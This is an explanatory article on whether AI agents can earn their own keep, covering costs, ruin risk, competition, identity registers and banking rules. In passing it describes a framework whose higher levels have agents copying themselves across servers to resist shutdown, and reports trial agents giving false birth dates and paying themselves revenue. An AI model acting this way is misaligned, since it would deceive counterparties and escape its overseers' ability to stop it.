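# Can an AI agent live off its own earnings? Earning, buying resources and reinvesting without human help

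## What would it mean for an AI agent to support itself?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent runs the model in a loop with tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, so that it can plan and act over many steps. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Claude's maker Anthropic, describes the loop as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until the agent finishes the task or needs to ask a person something. In this description, an agent has four parts: the model, a harness (the instructions and limits the model works under), the tools, and an environment (the computer, files and accounts the agent can reach). The word "agent" has no agreed definition, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses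 a broader one that includes any AI system with tools for acting.

Nearly all AI agents work for a person or company that opens the accounts, pays the bills and keeps whatever the work earns. When Anthropic sampled about a million actions by agents running on its models, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. But an agent that can write software and send invoices could in principle run a small business and pay its own bills from the income. In February 2026, a developer using the name Sigil announced "the first AI that earns its existence". Judging that claim requires knowing what the agent has to earn and what would count as earning it.

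### Why an agent costs money to run

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Companies usually charge for it by the token, a piece of a word, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest public models, lists $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written.

Even at these low prices, an agent's input costs add up, because the software typically sends the model the whole history of the task at every step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to that history. The model will have read 2.55 million tokens after 50 steps and 10.1 million after 100, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the reading. At $8 per million, the 100 steps cost about $81, excluding the model's output. Providers reduce this cost with caching, a discount on text that the model has recently read. At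 Anthropic's cache price of $0.20 per million, the input for the same 100 steps costs about $3.60.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software faults, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical conversation about code, and reading accounted for most of the cost even with caching. Costs were also hard to predict. When the same model worked on the same fault four times, the most expensive run cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a smaller spread, a factor of 1.34 between repeated runs of an identical task description, so the variation seems to depend on the task and the set-up.

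An agent also has to pay for the inference it uses on jobs it fails, and no customer will cover that bill, whereas a human freelancer who fails at a job loses time. Bai and colleagues found that models generally spent more tokens on the 100 faults that none of them could fix than on the 230 that all of them fixed, probably because the models could not reliably recognise a hopeless task and give up.

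An agent also spends money while it waits for work. OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents, made it standard for an agent to wake at a set interval, look for something to do, and act if it finds anything. Users call this feature the heartbeat. Christopher (2026) points out in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that every heartbeat uses inference, and an agent left on overnight can run up a large bill.

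The hourly cost of running an agent varies widely. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, has advertised about one dollar an hour for one of its models in certain configurations. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial with real money in which seven agents used around $2,800 of inference over 72 hours. That is roughly $5.50 per agent per hour, even though almost all of them chose to sleep most of the time. At that rate, an agent with $500 and no sales would run out of money in under four days.

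### Once round the loop

Suppose an AI agent turns scans of old sheet music into clean, printable parts. Somebody gives it $500 in seed capital, the money an agent starts with before it has earned anything. The agent spends some of it on inference and a rented server, builds a web shop and converts a few sample pieces. A choir director orders a set of parts for $30. The payment arrives in a bank account or in a wallet, a cryptographic key pair that gives whoever holds the private key control of digital money. The agent uses the payment to buy more inference and hosting. It reinvests any surplus, perhaps in advertising or in a better model for difficult scans, and repeats the cycle.

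*AI Agent Economics* (2026) models this cycle as credit accounting in a simulated world. Each day, an agent's credit falls by a fixed charge per call to the model and a daily charge, and rises by the pay for each piece of work that passes. Transfers to and from other agents also change it. An agent drops out when its credit reaches zero. Sigil's project, the Automaton, applies the same rule to real money. The software monitors its wallet balance, spends less when the balance runs low, and stops when nothing is left. Christopher noted that at launch nobody had verified whether the associated computing marketplace could deliver at any meaningful scale.

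An agent needs five things to earn, buy resources and reinvest without human help. It needs an identity, so that banks, shops and customers will deal with it and can tell it apart from a fraud. It needs capital to cover its bills until its first sale. It needs a means of payment, to take money from customers and pay suppliers. It needs resource discovery, the ability to find computing, tools and services, compare their prices and choose among them. And it needs risk management, because a theft, a bad purchase or a slow month can empty the account of a business that would otherwise have done well.

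Proposals for supplying these things are further along than working systems. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes agents that have identities independent of any human operator, control their own wallets and build reputations from public records of past work. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reviews an existing platform, Agentverse, where agents advertise services to one another. Agentverse supports payments, but its reputation system is only a single star rating, and it has no lending, insurance or automatic price discovery.

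An agent is self-funding when it earns enough to cover all its operating costs, even if it depends on a person every day. It keeps the full loop going when sales to outsiders cover all its costs, it does its own buying, and no human steps in.

### Four levels of independence

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful definition of a self-supporting agent. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without needing ongoing human participation. Such a system has four properties. It works without real-time human oversight. It gets and spends resources without a fixed human sponsor. It can move or copy itself between computers, which makes it hard for any single party to shut down. It can also change its strategies,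 tools or code when conditions change.

Since no system is likely to acquire all four at once, Qu and colleagues arrange them in ascending levels. At Level 1, a sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment, and can end the agent by stopping the program or revoking its passwords. Most agents in use today are at this level. A Level 2 agent controls its own funds, can buy its own services, and is expected to earn enough to cover its operating costs over some chosen period. It still depends on a particular server or account, and whoever controls that can switch it off however much money it has. A Level 3 agent does not depend on any one server. It rents new machines, copies its keys and memory to them, and survives as long as it starts new copies faster than others take them down. Level 4 adds self-adaptation, meaning that the agent proposes changes to its own methods, tests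 them, deploys them and reverses the ones that fail.

Whether an agent can live off its own earnings is a question about Level 2. The agent does not have to be hard to shut down. An agent on a single rented server could support itself, just as a corner shop does even though its landlord could end the lease. The upper two levels matter mostly for what would happen if such agents spread.

Qu and colleagues regard self-sovereign agents as a near-term possibility, but they concede that in April 2026 there was still little evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods in realistic conditions. One reason they gave was a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, but Anthropic now reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Their other reasons have less to do with skill. Small mistakes early in a long job can affect all the later work, an agent that rewrites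 its own methods can break things that used to work, and few benchmarks measure revenue and cost together. Even a perfect score on freelance projects would not show whether an agent could find clients and still make money after paying for inference.

### Five tests for a claim of success

A claim that an agent supports itself has to pass five tests. The agent's revenue must come from outsiders. Its accounts must cover every cost, including inference. The agent must do the buying itself, and no human can rescue it. It must also keep running long enough for luck to average out.

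Agents have failed the test about outsiders. Money from an owner, an owner's friends or the agent itself is a subsidy, even when it arrives as a payment for the product. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent named Saul had 24 hours to grow an iPhone app. It spent $99.50 on a campaign of fifty testers and designed it to encourage them to pay for the app, in effect paying people to become customers. In the company's later trial with seven agents, one agent paid itself $5, which Bottleneck Labs rightly excluded from revenue.

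An agent's operating cost includes everything needed to keep it running and selling: inference, hosting, tools, advertising, fees and failed attempts. Inference is the largest of these, but it is usually left out. The seven agents' bank balances fell by about $360, from $2,100 to about $1,740, but with inference included, the loss was nearly $3,200.

Even when an agent's costs are counted correctly, someone else may pay them. Bottleneck Labs gave the agent Saul unlimited tokens, so Saul had no inference bill to pay and no reason to look for a cheaper model. Buying resources also takes skill and can be an obstacle in itself, because the agent has to choose a supplier, pass the supplier's checks and get a payment through. If the owner does all this with their own credit card, the agent hasn't shown that it could do it alone.

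The rule against rescue is the one most open to argument, because human help varies in degree. Human intervention here means any act by a person that keeps the loop going, such as opening an account, fixing an error, adding money or finding customers. Much of it is easy to overlook. Anthropic sampled half a million completed turns (stretches of work from start to stop) by its coding agent and found that when the agent stopped of its own accord, 12% of the time it was to request missing passwords or access, which a person has to provide. Favours from strangers also count. When a check against bots kept Saul off the forum of a patients' support group, the agent asked the group's founder to post on its behalf, and the founder agreed, which meant a person was finding customers for it for free.

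Duration matters because a business that loses money on average can still show a profit for a while. Suppose an agent loses $2 a day on average, and its daily result typically varies by $40 either way. If the days are independent, it has about a 39% chance of showing a profit after a month, 17% after a year and 5% after three years. If a hundred people each launch such an agent, around 39 of them can report a profitable first month, and the public will hear about those. Qu and colleagues argue that self-sufficiency need not be continuous, and that profitable spells in a narrow line of work would be enough. That seems fair, provided the profitable spells earn enough to cover the idle ones and the record includes both.

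The sheet-music agent shows that a sound business can still fall short. Suppose it belongs to a retired teacher and has sold $1,900 of work a month for 14 months, all to strangers. Inference costs $700 a month, advertising $240, fees and refunds $150, and hosting $60. The profit is $750 a month, or $10,500 over the 14 months. The agent is self-funding by any reasonable standard, and it passes the tests on revenue and costs and probably the one on duration.

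But the teacher opened the bank account with her own passport, and the inference is charged to her card. The payment company froze the shop twice, and both times she phoned to have it released. If she lost interest, the card would eventually expire, the inference provider would stop serving the agent, and the agent would halt with $10,500 it could not use. The agent fails on buying and on rescue, and higher margins would not change that.

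Trading algorithms raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Software has traded securities at a profit for years, so it may seem to have been supporting itself for a long time. One of the strongest examples is XTX Markets, a British trading firm that uses machine learning to forecast the prices of more than 53,000 financial instruments and trades on the forecasts. Its three main British companies made a combined profit of £1.71 billion in 2025 (Chmiel, 2026, *XTX Markets Revenue Rises 43% to £3.93 Billion in 2025*), and its UK profit has exceeded £1 billion every year since 2022. The revenue comes from outsiders, the accounts include the costs of computing, wages and tax, and four such years are unlikely to be luck.

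The profits also go back into computing. XTX Markets (2025) announced a plan to invest over €1 billion in data centres in Finland because its need for computing had outgrown what it could lease. But the firm's managers made that decision, and Finnish contractors are building the data centres on their instructions. The algorithm only forecasts prices. Some 300 employees do the rest of the work, including choosing suppliers, signing contracts and deciding what to do with the surplus.

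The law also requires some of those people. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which Britain kept after leaving the EU, requires firms that trade by algorithm to employ enough skilled staff to manage their systems. Someone designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update, and the firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Article 16 of the copy in the British financial regulator's handbook, the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, also requires the trader in charge to monitor the algorithm in real time whenever it is sending orders. A firm under these rules that automated every trade would still fail the test on human intervention.

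## When do the sums add up?

Qu and colleagues write the requirement that an agent cover its operating cost as a break-even condition:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transaction fees + retries

All the terms cover the same period, such as a day or a week, and expected revenue is the average over many such periods. "Cloud" means rented computing and storage, and "retries" means the cost of failed attempts.

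The condition leaves out the cost of advertising, refunds and the time of anyone who helps, including unpaid time. The only payment fees it counts are those on cryptocurrency payments, so an agent that takes cards has to add the card processor's fees.

### One report every two days

Suppose an agent sells reports on the permits a person needs to open a food stall in a given town. A report costs $49, and the agent sells one every two days on average. Its accounts, with made-up figures, look like this:

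| | Per day | Per report |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $24.50 | $49 |
| Advertising | $10.00 | $20 |
| Inference | $9.00 | $18 |
| Hosting | $3.00 | $6 |
| Fees and retries | $1.50 | $3 |
| Surplus | $1.00 | $2 |

The agent earns $1 a day more than it spends, but a single refund cancels 49 days of surplus. If its owner spends two hours a month helping it and could earn $20 an hour elsewhere, that help costs $40 a month, more than the agent's surplus of about $30. The agent's inference bill is also far lower than was typical for the agents in Bottleneck Labs' seven-agent trial.

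The advertising cost of a sale is the price of a click divided by the conversion rate, the share of visitors who buy. At $0.80 a click and a conversion rate of 4%, the agent pays for 25 visitors to get one buyer, which costs $20. At 2%, it needs 50 visitors and pays $40. To keep selling a report every two days, it would then have to spend $20 a day on advertising and would lose $9 a day. Seed capital of $300 would last about 33 days.

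The agent stops making money after a much smaller change, either a fall in the conversion rate from 4% to 3.6% or a rise in the price of a click from 80 to 88 cents.

A new agent doesn't know its conversion rate and has to pay for visitors to find out, at $80 per hundred. With a hundred visitors, a page that converts at 2% has about a 14% chance of selling four or more reports, which would make it look like a page that converts at 4%. A page that converts at 4% has about a 23% chance of selling two or fewer. An agent with $300 can't run many of these tests before it has to commit.

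### Cheaper inference and longer jobs

Inference makes up 38% of this agent's costs, and its price has been falling, at a rate that depends on what is held fixed. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) had earlier put the fall at five- to tenfold a year.

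In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) got a far smaller number by adjusting the posted prices of all the models on sale for their capability. The adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but it didn't fall at all in the last six months. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per completed task, though the token counts behind that result came from a single measurement in mid-2026.

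These findings are compatible because Roodman and Bye measured the price drop available to a buyer who needs a fixed level of quality and always switches to the cheapest model that provides it, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models. If last year's quality is good enough for permit reports, the agent might cut its $9 a day to less than $1 within a year. At Zhu's rate, it would still pay $5.40 a day.

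*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the prices of cheap models halve about every 1.1 years, while those of the most expensive models show no clear trend. An agent might therefore save nothing from falling prices if its customers come to expect the best model available.

AI models became cheaper to use in the second half of 2026, which helps an agent cover its costs. An index of what buyers pay per million tokens fell from $2.07 in late May to below $1 in October, according to Phillips (2026) in *The AI boom has a new complication*. Businesses had switched to cheaper models, OpenAI and Anthropic had cut their prices, and agents were making more use of cached text. But the rental price of GPUs, the chips that run the models, rose during the year, Phillips (2026) reported a month later in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. He says the industry earns less from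 its customers than it spends on serving them. An agent that breaks even only at such prices is partly living off the providers' investors, and it could fail if those investors stop covering the losses.

Even free inference would leave the permit agent with costs of $14.50 a day, most of it advertising.

The agent's profit depends on the length of the job as well as the price of a token. Suppose a skilled person would need two hours to write the permit report, and the agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. Suppose also that it completes half of all 20-hour jobs. It will then complete about 93% of two-hour jobs, so retries add little to the bill. On a 40-hour job it succeeds a quarter of the time. Each attempt costs 20 times as much as a report, or $360, so a finished job takes $1,440 of inference on average. At the report's rate per hour of human work,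 the customer pays $980. The agent therefore makes money on short reports and loses it on long projects, though it can complete both. This calculation favors the agent because it assumes that the cost of an attempt is proportional to its length and that the agent can detect every failure at no cost.

Measured costs rise in a similar way. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, to work out what agents cost per hour of the human work they replace. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on software tasks that take a person 45 minutes and about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, which is roughly the price of a human engineer. Ord warns that the costs for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high. His method probably overstates them further, since it divides a budget big enough for the hardest tasks by the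 length of a middling one. The models are also more than a year old, so the dollar figures are of little use now. For an agent choosing what to sell, though, work well within its model's ability is probably still much cheaper per hour than work at the limit.

### How a profitable agent goes broke

Meeting the break-even condition doesn't guarantee survival, because expected revenue is an average and the agent can run out of money in a bad week. If the permit agent's sales arrive at random, it should expect no sales in about 3% of weeks, or one or two weeks a year. Each of those weeks costs it $164.50.

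A standard approximation gives the chance that a business with a steady average surplus will ever run out of money:

chance of ruin ≈ exp(−2mx/v)

Here m is the average daily surplus, x is the starting capital, and v is the variance of the daily result, which measures how widely it varies around its average. The risk falls exponentially as x grows. To lose $600, the agent must first lose $300 and then lose another $300, with the same odds each time. If the chance of losing $300 is p, the chance of losing $600 is p², and every extra $300 multiplies the risk by p again.

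The permit agent has m = 1. With half a sale a day at $49 each, v is 0.5 × 49², or about 1,200. If the agent starts with $300, its chance of going broke at some point is about 61%. With $1,000, the chance is about 19%. The agent would need about $1,800, or 77 days of operating costs, to bring the chance down to 5%. Qu and colleagues say that an agent should keep reserves to absorb variance, and the formula gives the size those reserves need to be.

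Doubling the surplus reduces the risk of ruin by the same amount as doubling the capital. With no surplus, the exponent is zero, so ruin is certain and more capital only delays it.

Smaller, more frequent sales can also reduce the risk of ruin. If the agent sold ten times as many reports at $4.90 each, its revenue would be the same, but the variance would fall to about 120, and with $300 its chance of ruin would be under 1%. However, it would have to find each buyer for $2 instead of $20, so at 80 cents a click, 40% of clicks would have to lead to a sale. Small, frequent payments are safest for an agent whose customers come back without further advertising.

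The formula probably understates the danger. It holds only if each day is independent of the last and the average surplus never changes, but in practice bad days come in runs, for example after a search engine changes its rankings. An agent can cut its spending as its balance falls, though cutting advertising also cuts sales. The agent also may not notice that it has become unprofitable, because luck affects the results so much that even a full year of accounts would not be enough to reliably tell a surplus of $1 a day from a loss of $1 a day.

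### When reinvestment produces growth

An agent grows by reinvesting only if the next dollar it spends brings back more than a dollar, whatever its earlier dollars earned on average. The permit agent's hosting bill stays the same however much it sells, so one more report adds only $41 in costs: $20 for advertising, $18 for inference and $3 for fees and retries. The report sells for $49, so each extra dollar spent brings back about $1.20.

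If that rate held, an agent that spent $41, got its money back within a week and reinvested all of it would have about $435,000 after a year. By then it would have to sell nearly 9,000 reports a week, which is more than the number of people opening food stalls.

The return falls long before that point. Advertising tends to reach the keenest buyers first, so later visitors are less interested. Once fewer than about 2.9% of the visitors added by extra spending buy a report, each extra report costs more to sell than it brings in, and the agent should stop buying advertising even though its business as a whole is still profitable. Computing seldom limits a business this small. The agent can always buy more tokens at the posted price, but they don't attract customers.

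An agent's customers might include other agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) expects that agents doing scientific research for their organisations will need ways to pay other agents for the resources they use. These agents could place large numbers of orders at any hour. They would enlarge the market, but their organisations' budgets would still limit what they could spend.

The agent can also invest in lowering its costs, which needs no new customers. Suppose it spends $100 on reorganising its work so that each report uses a third less inference. This saves $3 a day, so the investment pays for itself in 34 days. The agent's daily surplus rises from $1 to $4, and its chance of ruin falls from 61% to about 26%, even though it has spent a third of its capital. These gains are also limited, because the agent can't save more than the $9 a day it spends.

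If the agent spends $200 of its $300 on a new product that nobody wants, its chance of ruin rises to about 85%. An agent with a small surplus and little capital therefore has a good reason to keep its money, even when an experiment looks worthwhile on average.

### If anyone can run a copy

So far the permit agent has had no competitors. But its skill comes from a model that anyone can rent, and its instructions are easy to imitate. If it makes money, other people will set up similar agents. Some will charge less than $49, and others will bid more for the same clicks. A price cut of $2 is enough to remove the surplus. More generally, when sellers have the same costs and anyone can enter, new sellers keep arriving until the price falls to cost.

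Qu and colleagues apply this reasoning to human freelancers, whose pay they expect to fall as agents copy themselves cheaply. It also applies to the agents' own income. If inference cost half as much, the permit agent would earn $5.50 a day instead of $1, but only until its rivals made the same saving. The price of a report would then fall by about $9, passing the benefit to customers.

An agent whose income exactly equals its costs is self-funding, but it has no surplus, so it will eventually go broke. In a market where agents only break even, they would keep failing, and new ones with fresh seed capital would replace them. Investors would presumably stop supplying that capital unless prices rose enough to repay it, which should keep prices slightly above operating cost. Hobbyists who don't mind losing money could hold prices lower.

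*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes how AI agents could make markets more or less competitive. Agents may search more easily than human shoppers and know more about what is on offer, which would intensify competition between sellers. But the paper also reviews experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between them, and it cites real-world evidence from German petrol stations after 2017. Collusion of this sort works best when the same few sellers compete repeatedly, so it would be harder to sustain in a market that new sellers can enter quickly.

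In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues also expect lower costs of searching and contracting, along with congestion and price obfuscation that makes offers harder to compare. Obfuscation would help sellers keep their margins, but congestion would probably hurt them because customers who receive many automated pitches are expensive to reach.

One reply to the competition argument is that an agent can live on a series of temporary advantages. In the inference market, for example, OpenAI initially charged $15 per million tokens read for o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek offered a rival at $0.55. But Du's figures show a large premium for reasoning models again in the following quarter, so a company that keeps building new models can keep earning one.

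An agent would have to do the same with niches. If each one brings in $10 a day for two months before imitators arrive, the agent can spend up to $600 on finding the next. This works only if it is better than its rivals at finding niches, and renting a model doesn't give it that advantage. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of the same agent may make the same mistakes simultaneously, and the copies would probably share good ideas in the same way.

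Human prices seem high enough that an agent can fail often and still be cheaper. A consultant might charge $200 for the permit report, and much of what people charge pays for failed attempts. METR looked at a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, and The Decoder reports that each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500. Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

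But a seller can't charge much more than the buyer's next-best option costs. While that option is a consultant, the limit is $200. Once a second agent can write the report, the limit is whatever that agent charges. An agent can live off the prices humans charge for a while, perhaps for years in trades where buyers are slow to trust software, but other agents can still undercut those prices.

Reputation offers better protection, because a copy of the software starts without one. Suppose the permit agent converts 4% of visitors because it has two hundred good reviews, and a newcomer with none converts 2%. The newcomer has to spend $40 on advertising for each sale, which brings its total cost per report to $67. If it matches the $49 price, it loses $9 a day, or $540 over the 60 days it might need to collect enough reviews. Few people would invest that much for the chance to share a surplus of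 $1 a day, so the older agent can keep its small profit and may even be able to raise its price a little.

The protection is strongest where buyers can't easily judge quality. It may also favour a handful of sellers. Hadfield and Koh cite research in which buyers herd towards a few agents with long and favourable records. They also describe how production can favour large firms, since an agent's work can generate training data that improves its later work, and a firm can share the improvement among all its copies. The surplus may then last but go to a large company with thousands of agents, leaving little for an agent that has to support itself.

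Reputation is scarce only if it is hard to fake, and buyers have to know whose it is. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents might erase or falsify their records, and that owners might sell good records to one another. People and firms have legal identities that tie them to their past actions, but Hadfield and Koh wrote in September 2025 that no equivalent system yet existed for AI agents.

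## Can an agent have an identity and an account of its own?

An agent can control a wallet without anyone's permission, but as of December 2026 it cannot open an ordinary bank account or make a contract in its own right. A human business needs an identity to prove that it controls an account, carry a reputation from one deal to the next, and be held legally responsible. A cryptographic key is enough to prove control, but it helps only partly with reputation and doesn't give a cheated customer anyone to sue.

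### What a key can prove

A key pair is two linked numbers: a private key that the agent keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. When the agent signs a payment or a message with the private key, anyone can check the signature against the public key, and forging a signature is meant to be practically impossible. A customer who bought a permit report can therefore check that a later refund offer comes from the same seller.

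*The Agent Economy* points out that an agent can create a key pair and trade as soon as it starts running, because it needs nothing issued by a government. Qu and colleagues add that nobody can disable the resulting wallet at the level of the protocol, the shared rules by which the network processes payments. The money in the wallet is less secure, because agents often use stablecoins (digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar), and the companies that issue the main ones can freeze tokens at a given address.

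A valid signature shows that somebody used the key, but not whether it was the agent, its owner or a thief with a copy. Most agents run on a server that a person rents, and that person can usually read the key and so spend from the agent's wallet. *The Agent Economy* proposes running agents in a sealed part of the processor that hides the key from the machine's owner, though the owner could still switch the machine off.

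A key supports a reputation because buyers can link each deal signed with it to earlier ones. But new keys are free, so an agent with a bad record can switch to a new one, and buyers have good reason to distrust any newcomer.

*The Agent Economy* proposes replacing courts with smart contracts to settle disputes. These are programs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. The contract holds the buyer's payment and releases it when the seller meets set conditions. This works for a calculation whose result another program can verify, but it works badly for a permit report, because somebody has to find out whether the town really requires those permits, and both sides have to trust whoever does the checking.

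### A public register of agents

According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), an agent's identity should tie its wallet address to an operator, a software version, a list of permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. The best-known attempt to build something like this is ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents, which launched on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every ERC-8004 registration and review up to 13 May on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains.

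Registering an agent creates a numbered token, and whoever holds the token owns the agent's identity. The token points to a file that describes the agent and lists its services. The register also records a wallet for payments, and the owner can change it only by using a signature to prove control of the new wallet. Owners can transfer the token, and since reviews attach to the agent's number, a buyer presumably gets the old reviews too. That would make good records easy to buy and sell, as Hadfield and Koh feared.

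A separate registry holds the reviews. A reviewer submits a number and up to two labels for what the number measures, and can link to a file with details. The reviewer can also record a fingerprint of that file, which exposes any later change. The standard includes a third registry for independent checks of an agent's work, but Xiong and colleagues found that it wasn't running on any of the three blockchains.

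One review on BNB Smart Chain, shown in QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026), gives agent 6457 a score of 95 for "personality". The agent is a chatbot persona modelled on Sigil, the developer of the Automaton. The reviewer appears to be a bot that contributes material to such personas. The file linked from the review no longer matches its fingerprint and now contains a personality score of 47. The review would not help a customer decide whether to pay the agent for work.

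Scores on the register also use different scales. Some run from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, while some are yes-or-no answers or dollars of revenue. The registry's own summary function takes a plain average of whichever reviews the user selects. If an agent has n scores with an average of m, a single extra score can move the average to any target t:

extra score = (n + 1)t − nm

Suppose the permit agent has 200 reviews averaging 95. The registry would accept a score of −19,000, and that single score would bring the average down to zero.

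Limiting scores to 0 to 100 would prevent this, but a faker could still submit many reviews. Each costs only a network fee, with a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. A reputation this cheap to fake can't protect anyone's profits. Two hundred perfect reviews on Base would cost around 54 cents, while the permit agent's honest rival had to lose $540 to earn its reviews.

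The registry stops owners from reviewing their own agents, but it checks only the addresses registered to the owner and its operators. To estimate how many reviewers were really the same party, Xiong and colleagues traced who had first put money into each reviewer's wallet. They flagged wallets with a shared source, which made up 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. This method may flag some honest reviewers, since a company can fund wallets for many separate customers. However, the largest groups also moved from agent to agent, repeating the same scores and labels. Without reviews from flagged wallets, 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base would have no reviews.

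Actual use was much lower than the number of registrations suggests. Owners had registered 173,473 agents, but only roughly 12,000 had a valid file listing at least one service (3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base). On Base, Xiong and colleagues could match some payments to individual agents. The median agent had received 70 cents in about 14 weeks, which the permit agent would spend in 43 minutes. The median covers only one payment method, so some of these agents may have earned more through others.

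Xiong and colleagues recommend that every review refer to a verified payment or task. That alone wouldn't stop sellers from reviewing themselves, because they can buy from themselves and lose only the fees. Limiting the combined influence of all wallets funded from one source, which they also propose, would do more. The surest way to stop one person from posing as a thousand reviewers is still an identity check.

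### Why banks ask for a person

Banks and many platforms must verify a customer's legal identity, a check also called "know your customer". When the customer is a company, the bank looks for the people behind it. Increase (2026), an American company that provides banking services through software, asks its business customers in its account terms to name everyone who owns 25% or more of the business and one individual with significant managerial control. A business with no owner that large could leave the list of owners empty, but it would still have to name the individual in control, and a program doesn't count as an individual. The bank can ask for more information later, so someone has to stay reachable.

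An American company also needs a tax number before it can open an account. The IRS, the tax authority, requires the "responsible party" on the application to be an individual with a valid personal tax or social security number, unless the applicant is a government body. It makes some allowance for foreigners who have neither number. According to the State of Connecticut's *IRS Information*, a stand-in who acts in name only never qualifies, and an individual with authority to bind the company must sign the form. The law firm Nossaman, in *EIN Kleine Komplikation*, says the policy is meant to prevent fraud and reduce the number of "zombie entities", companies with no live person the IRS can contact. An agent's company with no person behind it would be a zombie entity in this sense.

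Other suppliers have similar requirements. Card networks expect a business to have a legal registration and a tax number. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires most large online marketplaces to collect a trader's name, address, identity document and payment details before the trader can sell to consumers. Cloud providers often ask for less, perhaps a phone number and a payment card, but a bank has usually checked the cardholder's identity. Even a simple form may require a date of birth, and agents in trials have given false ones.

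An agent with only a wallet can still deal with customers and suppliers who use cryptocurrency. The sheet-music agent would be unable to sell to most choir directors this way.

### Agents that are said to have companies

ClawBank, a project that builds financial services for agents, announced on 1 May 2026 that its agent Manfred had formed a company called Aineko LLC in Ohio. According to JBizNews, ClawBank claims that Manfred did this without being directly told to and obtained a tax number from the IRS. In the same announcement, ClawBank advertised company formation as a service for other agents, so it had a commercial interest in the story.

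Manfred may well have filled in and submitted the forms, but if the IRS followed its usual rules, the application named a living person as the responsible party and a person signed it. The evidence for a bank account is even weaker, since it comes from a manifesto published in Manfred's name. Da Costa's headline, *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*, refers instead to a wallet, which doesn't require a bank.

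Meow, an American business-banking company, has been more open about what the human does. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) announced on 28 May that an agent could use Meow to set up a company and a bank account in one conversation. The identity check still needs a human, "by design, not by limitation", according to Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC*. The agent sends the company's owner a link, and the owner enters a social security number, photographs a driving licence and takes a selfie. The agent then receives a digital key that lets it view the account and request payments.

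The agent can operate this account but does not own the money in it. Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude* explains that account holders can withdraw an agent's authority with one click. Meow also recommends a separate company for each agent, mainly so that a compromised agent can lose only its own balance. These features protect the owner whether or not the agent makes a profit.

An agent that needs a person to pass even a single identity check doesn't meet the requirement that no human step in, because opening an account is a human intervention and the bank can demand another at any time. If the person never intervenes again, they are arguably no more involved than a passive shareholder, and it seems reasonable to treat them that way when judging how well the agent runs a business.

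### Whose contract is it?

When an agent agrees to buy hosting, the contract generally binds the person or company using the agent. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no human reviewed the deal. The federal E-Sign Act requires the software's action to be legally attributable to the person bound by the contract. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats programs as tools of their users, so an AI agent is not an "agent" in the legal sense.

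If the teacher's sheet-music agent mistakenly orders five years of hosting, the teacher probably owes the money. It is less clear who would owe it if the agent placed the order after she died. The supplier might have a claim on her estate, or it might have no contract with anyone.

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have ruled out the simplest solution, which would be to make the agent a legal person. Their laws, passed between 2022 and 2024, don't necessarily prevent software from running a company, because the company is the legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and bar AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers.

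### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 and 2015 that American law already offers a way for software to control a company. A person forms a limited liability company (LLC), which can own property and make contracts separately from its owners, known as members. The person signs an operating agreement that commits the company to follow the software's decisions, transfers the relevant assets to the company, and then resigns as its only member. A widely used model statute dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern read this as a default rule that the operating agreement could override. Alternatively, two such companies could own each other.

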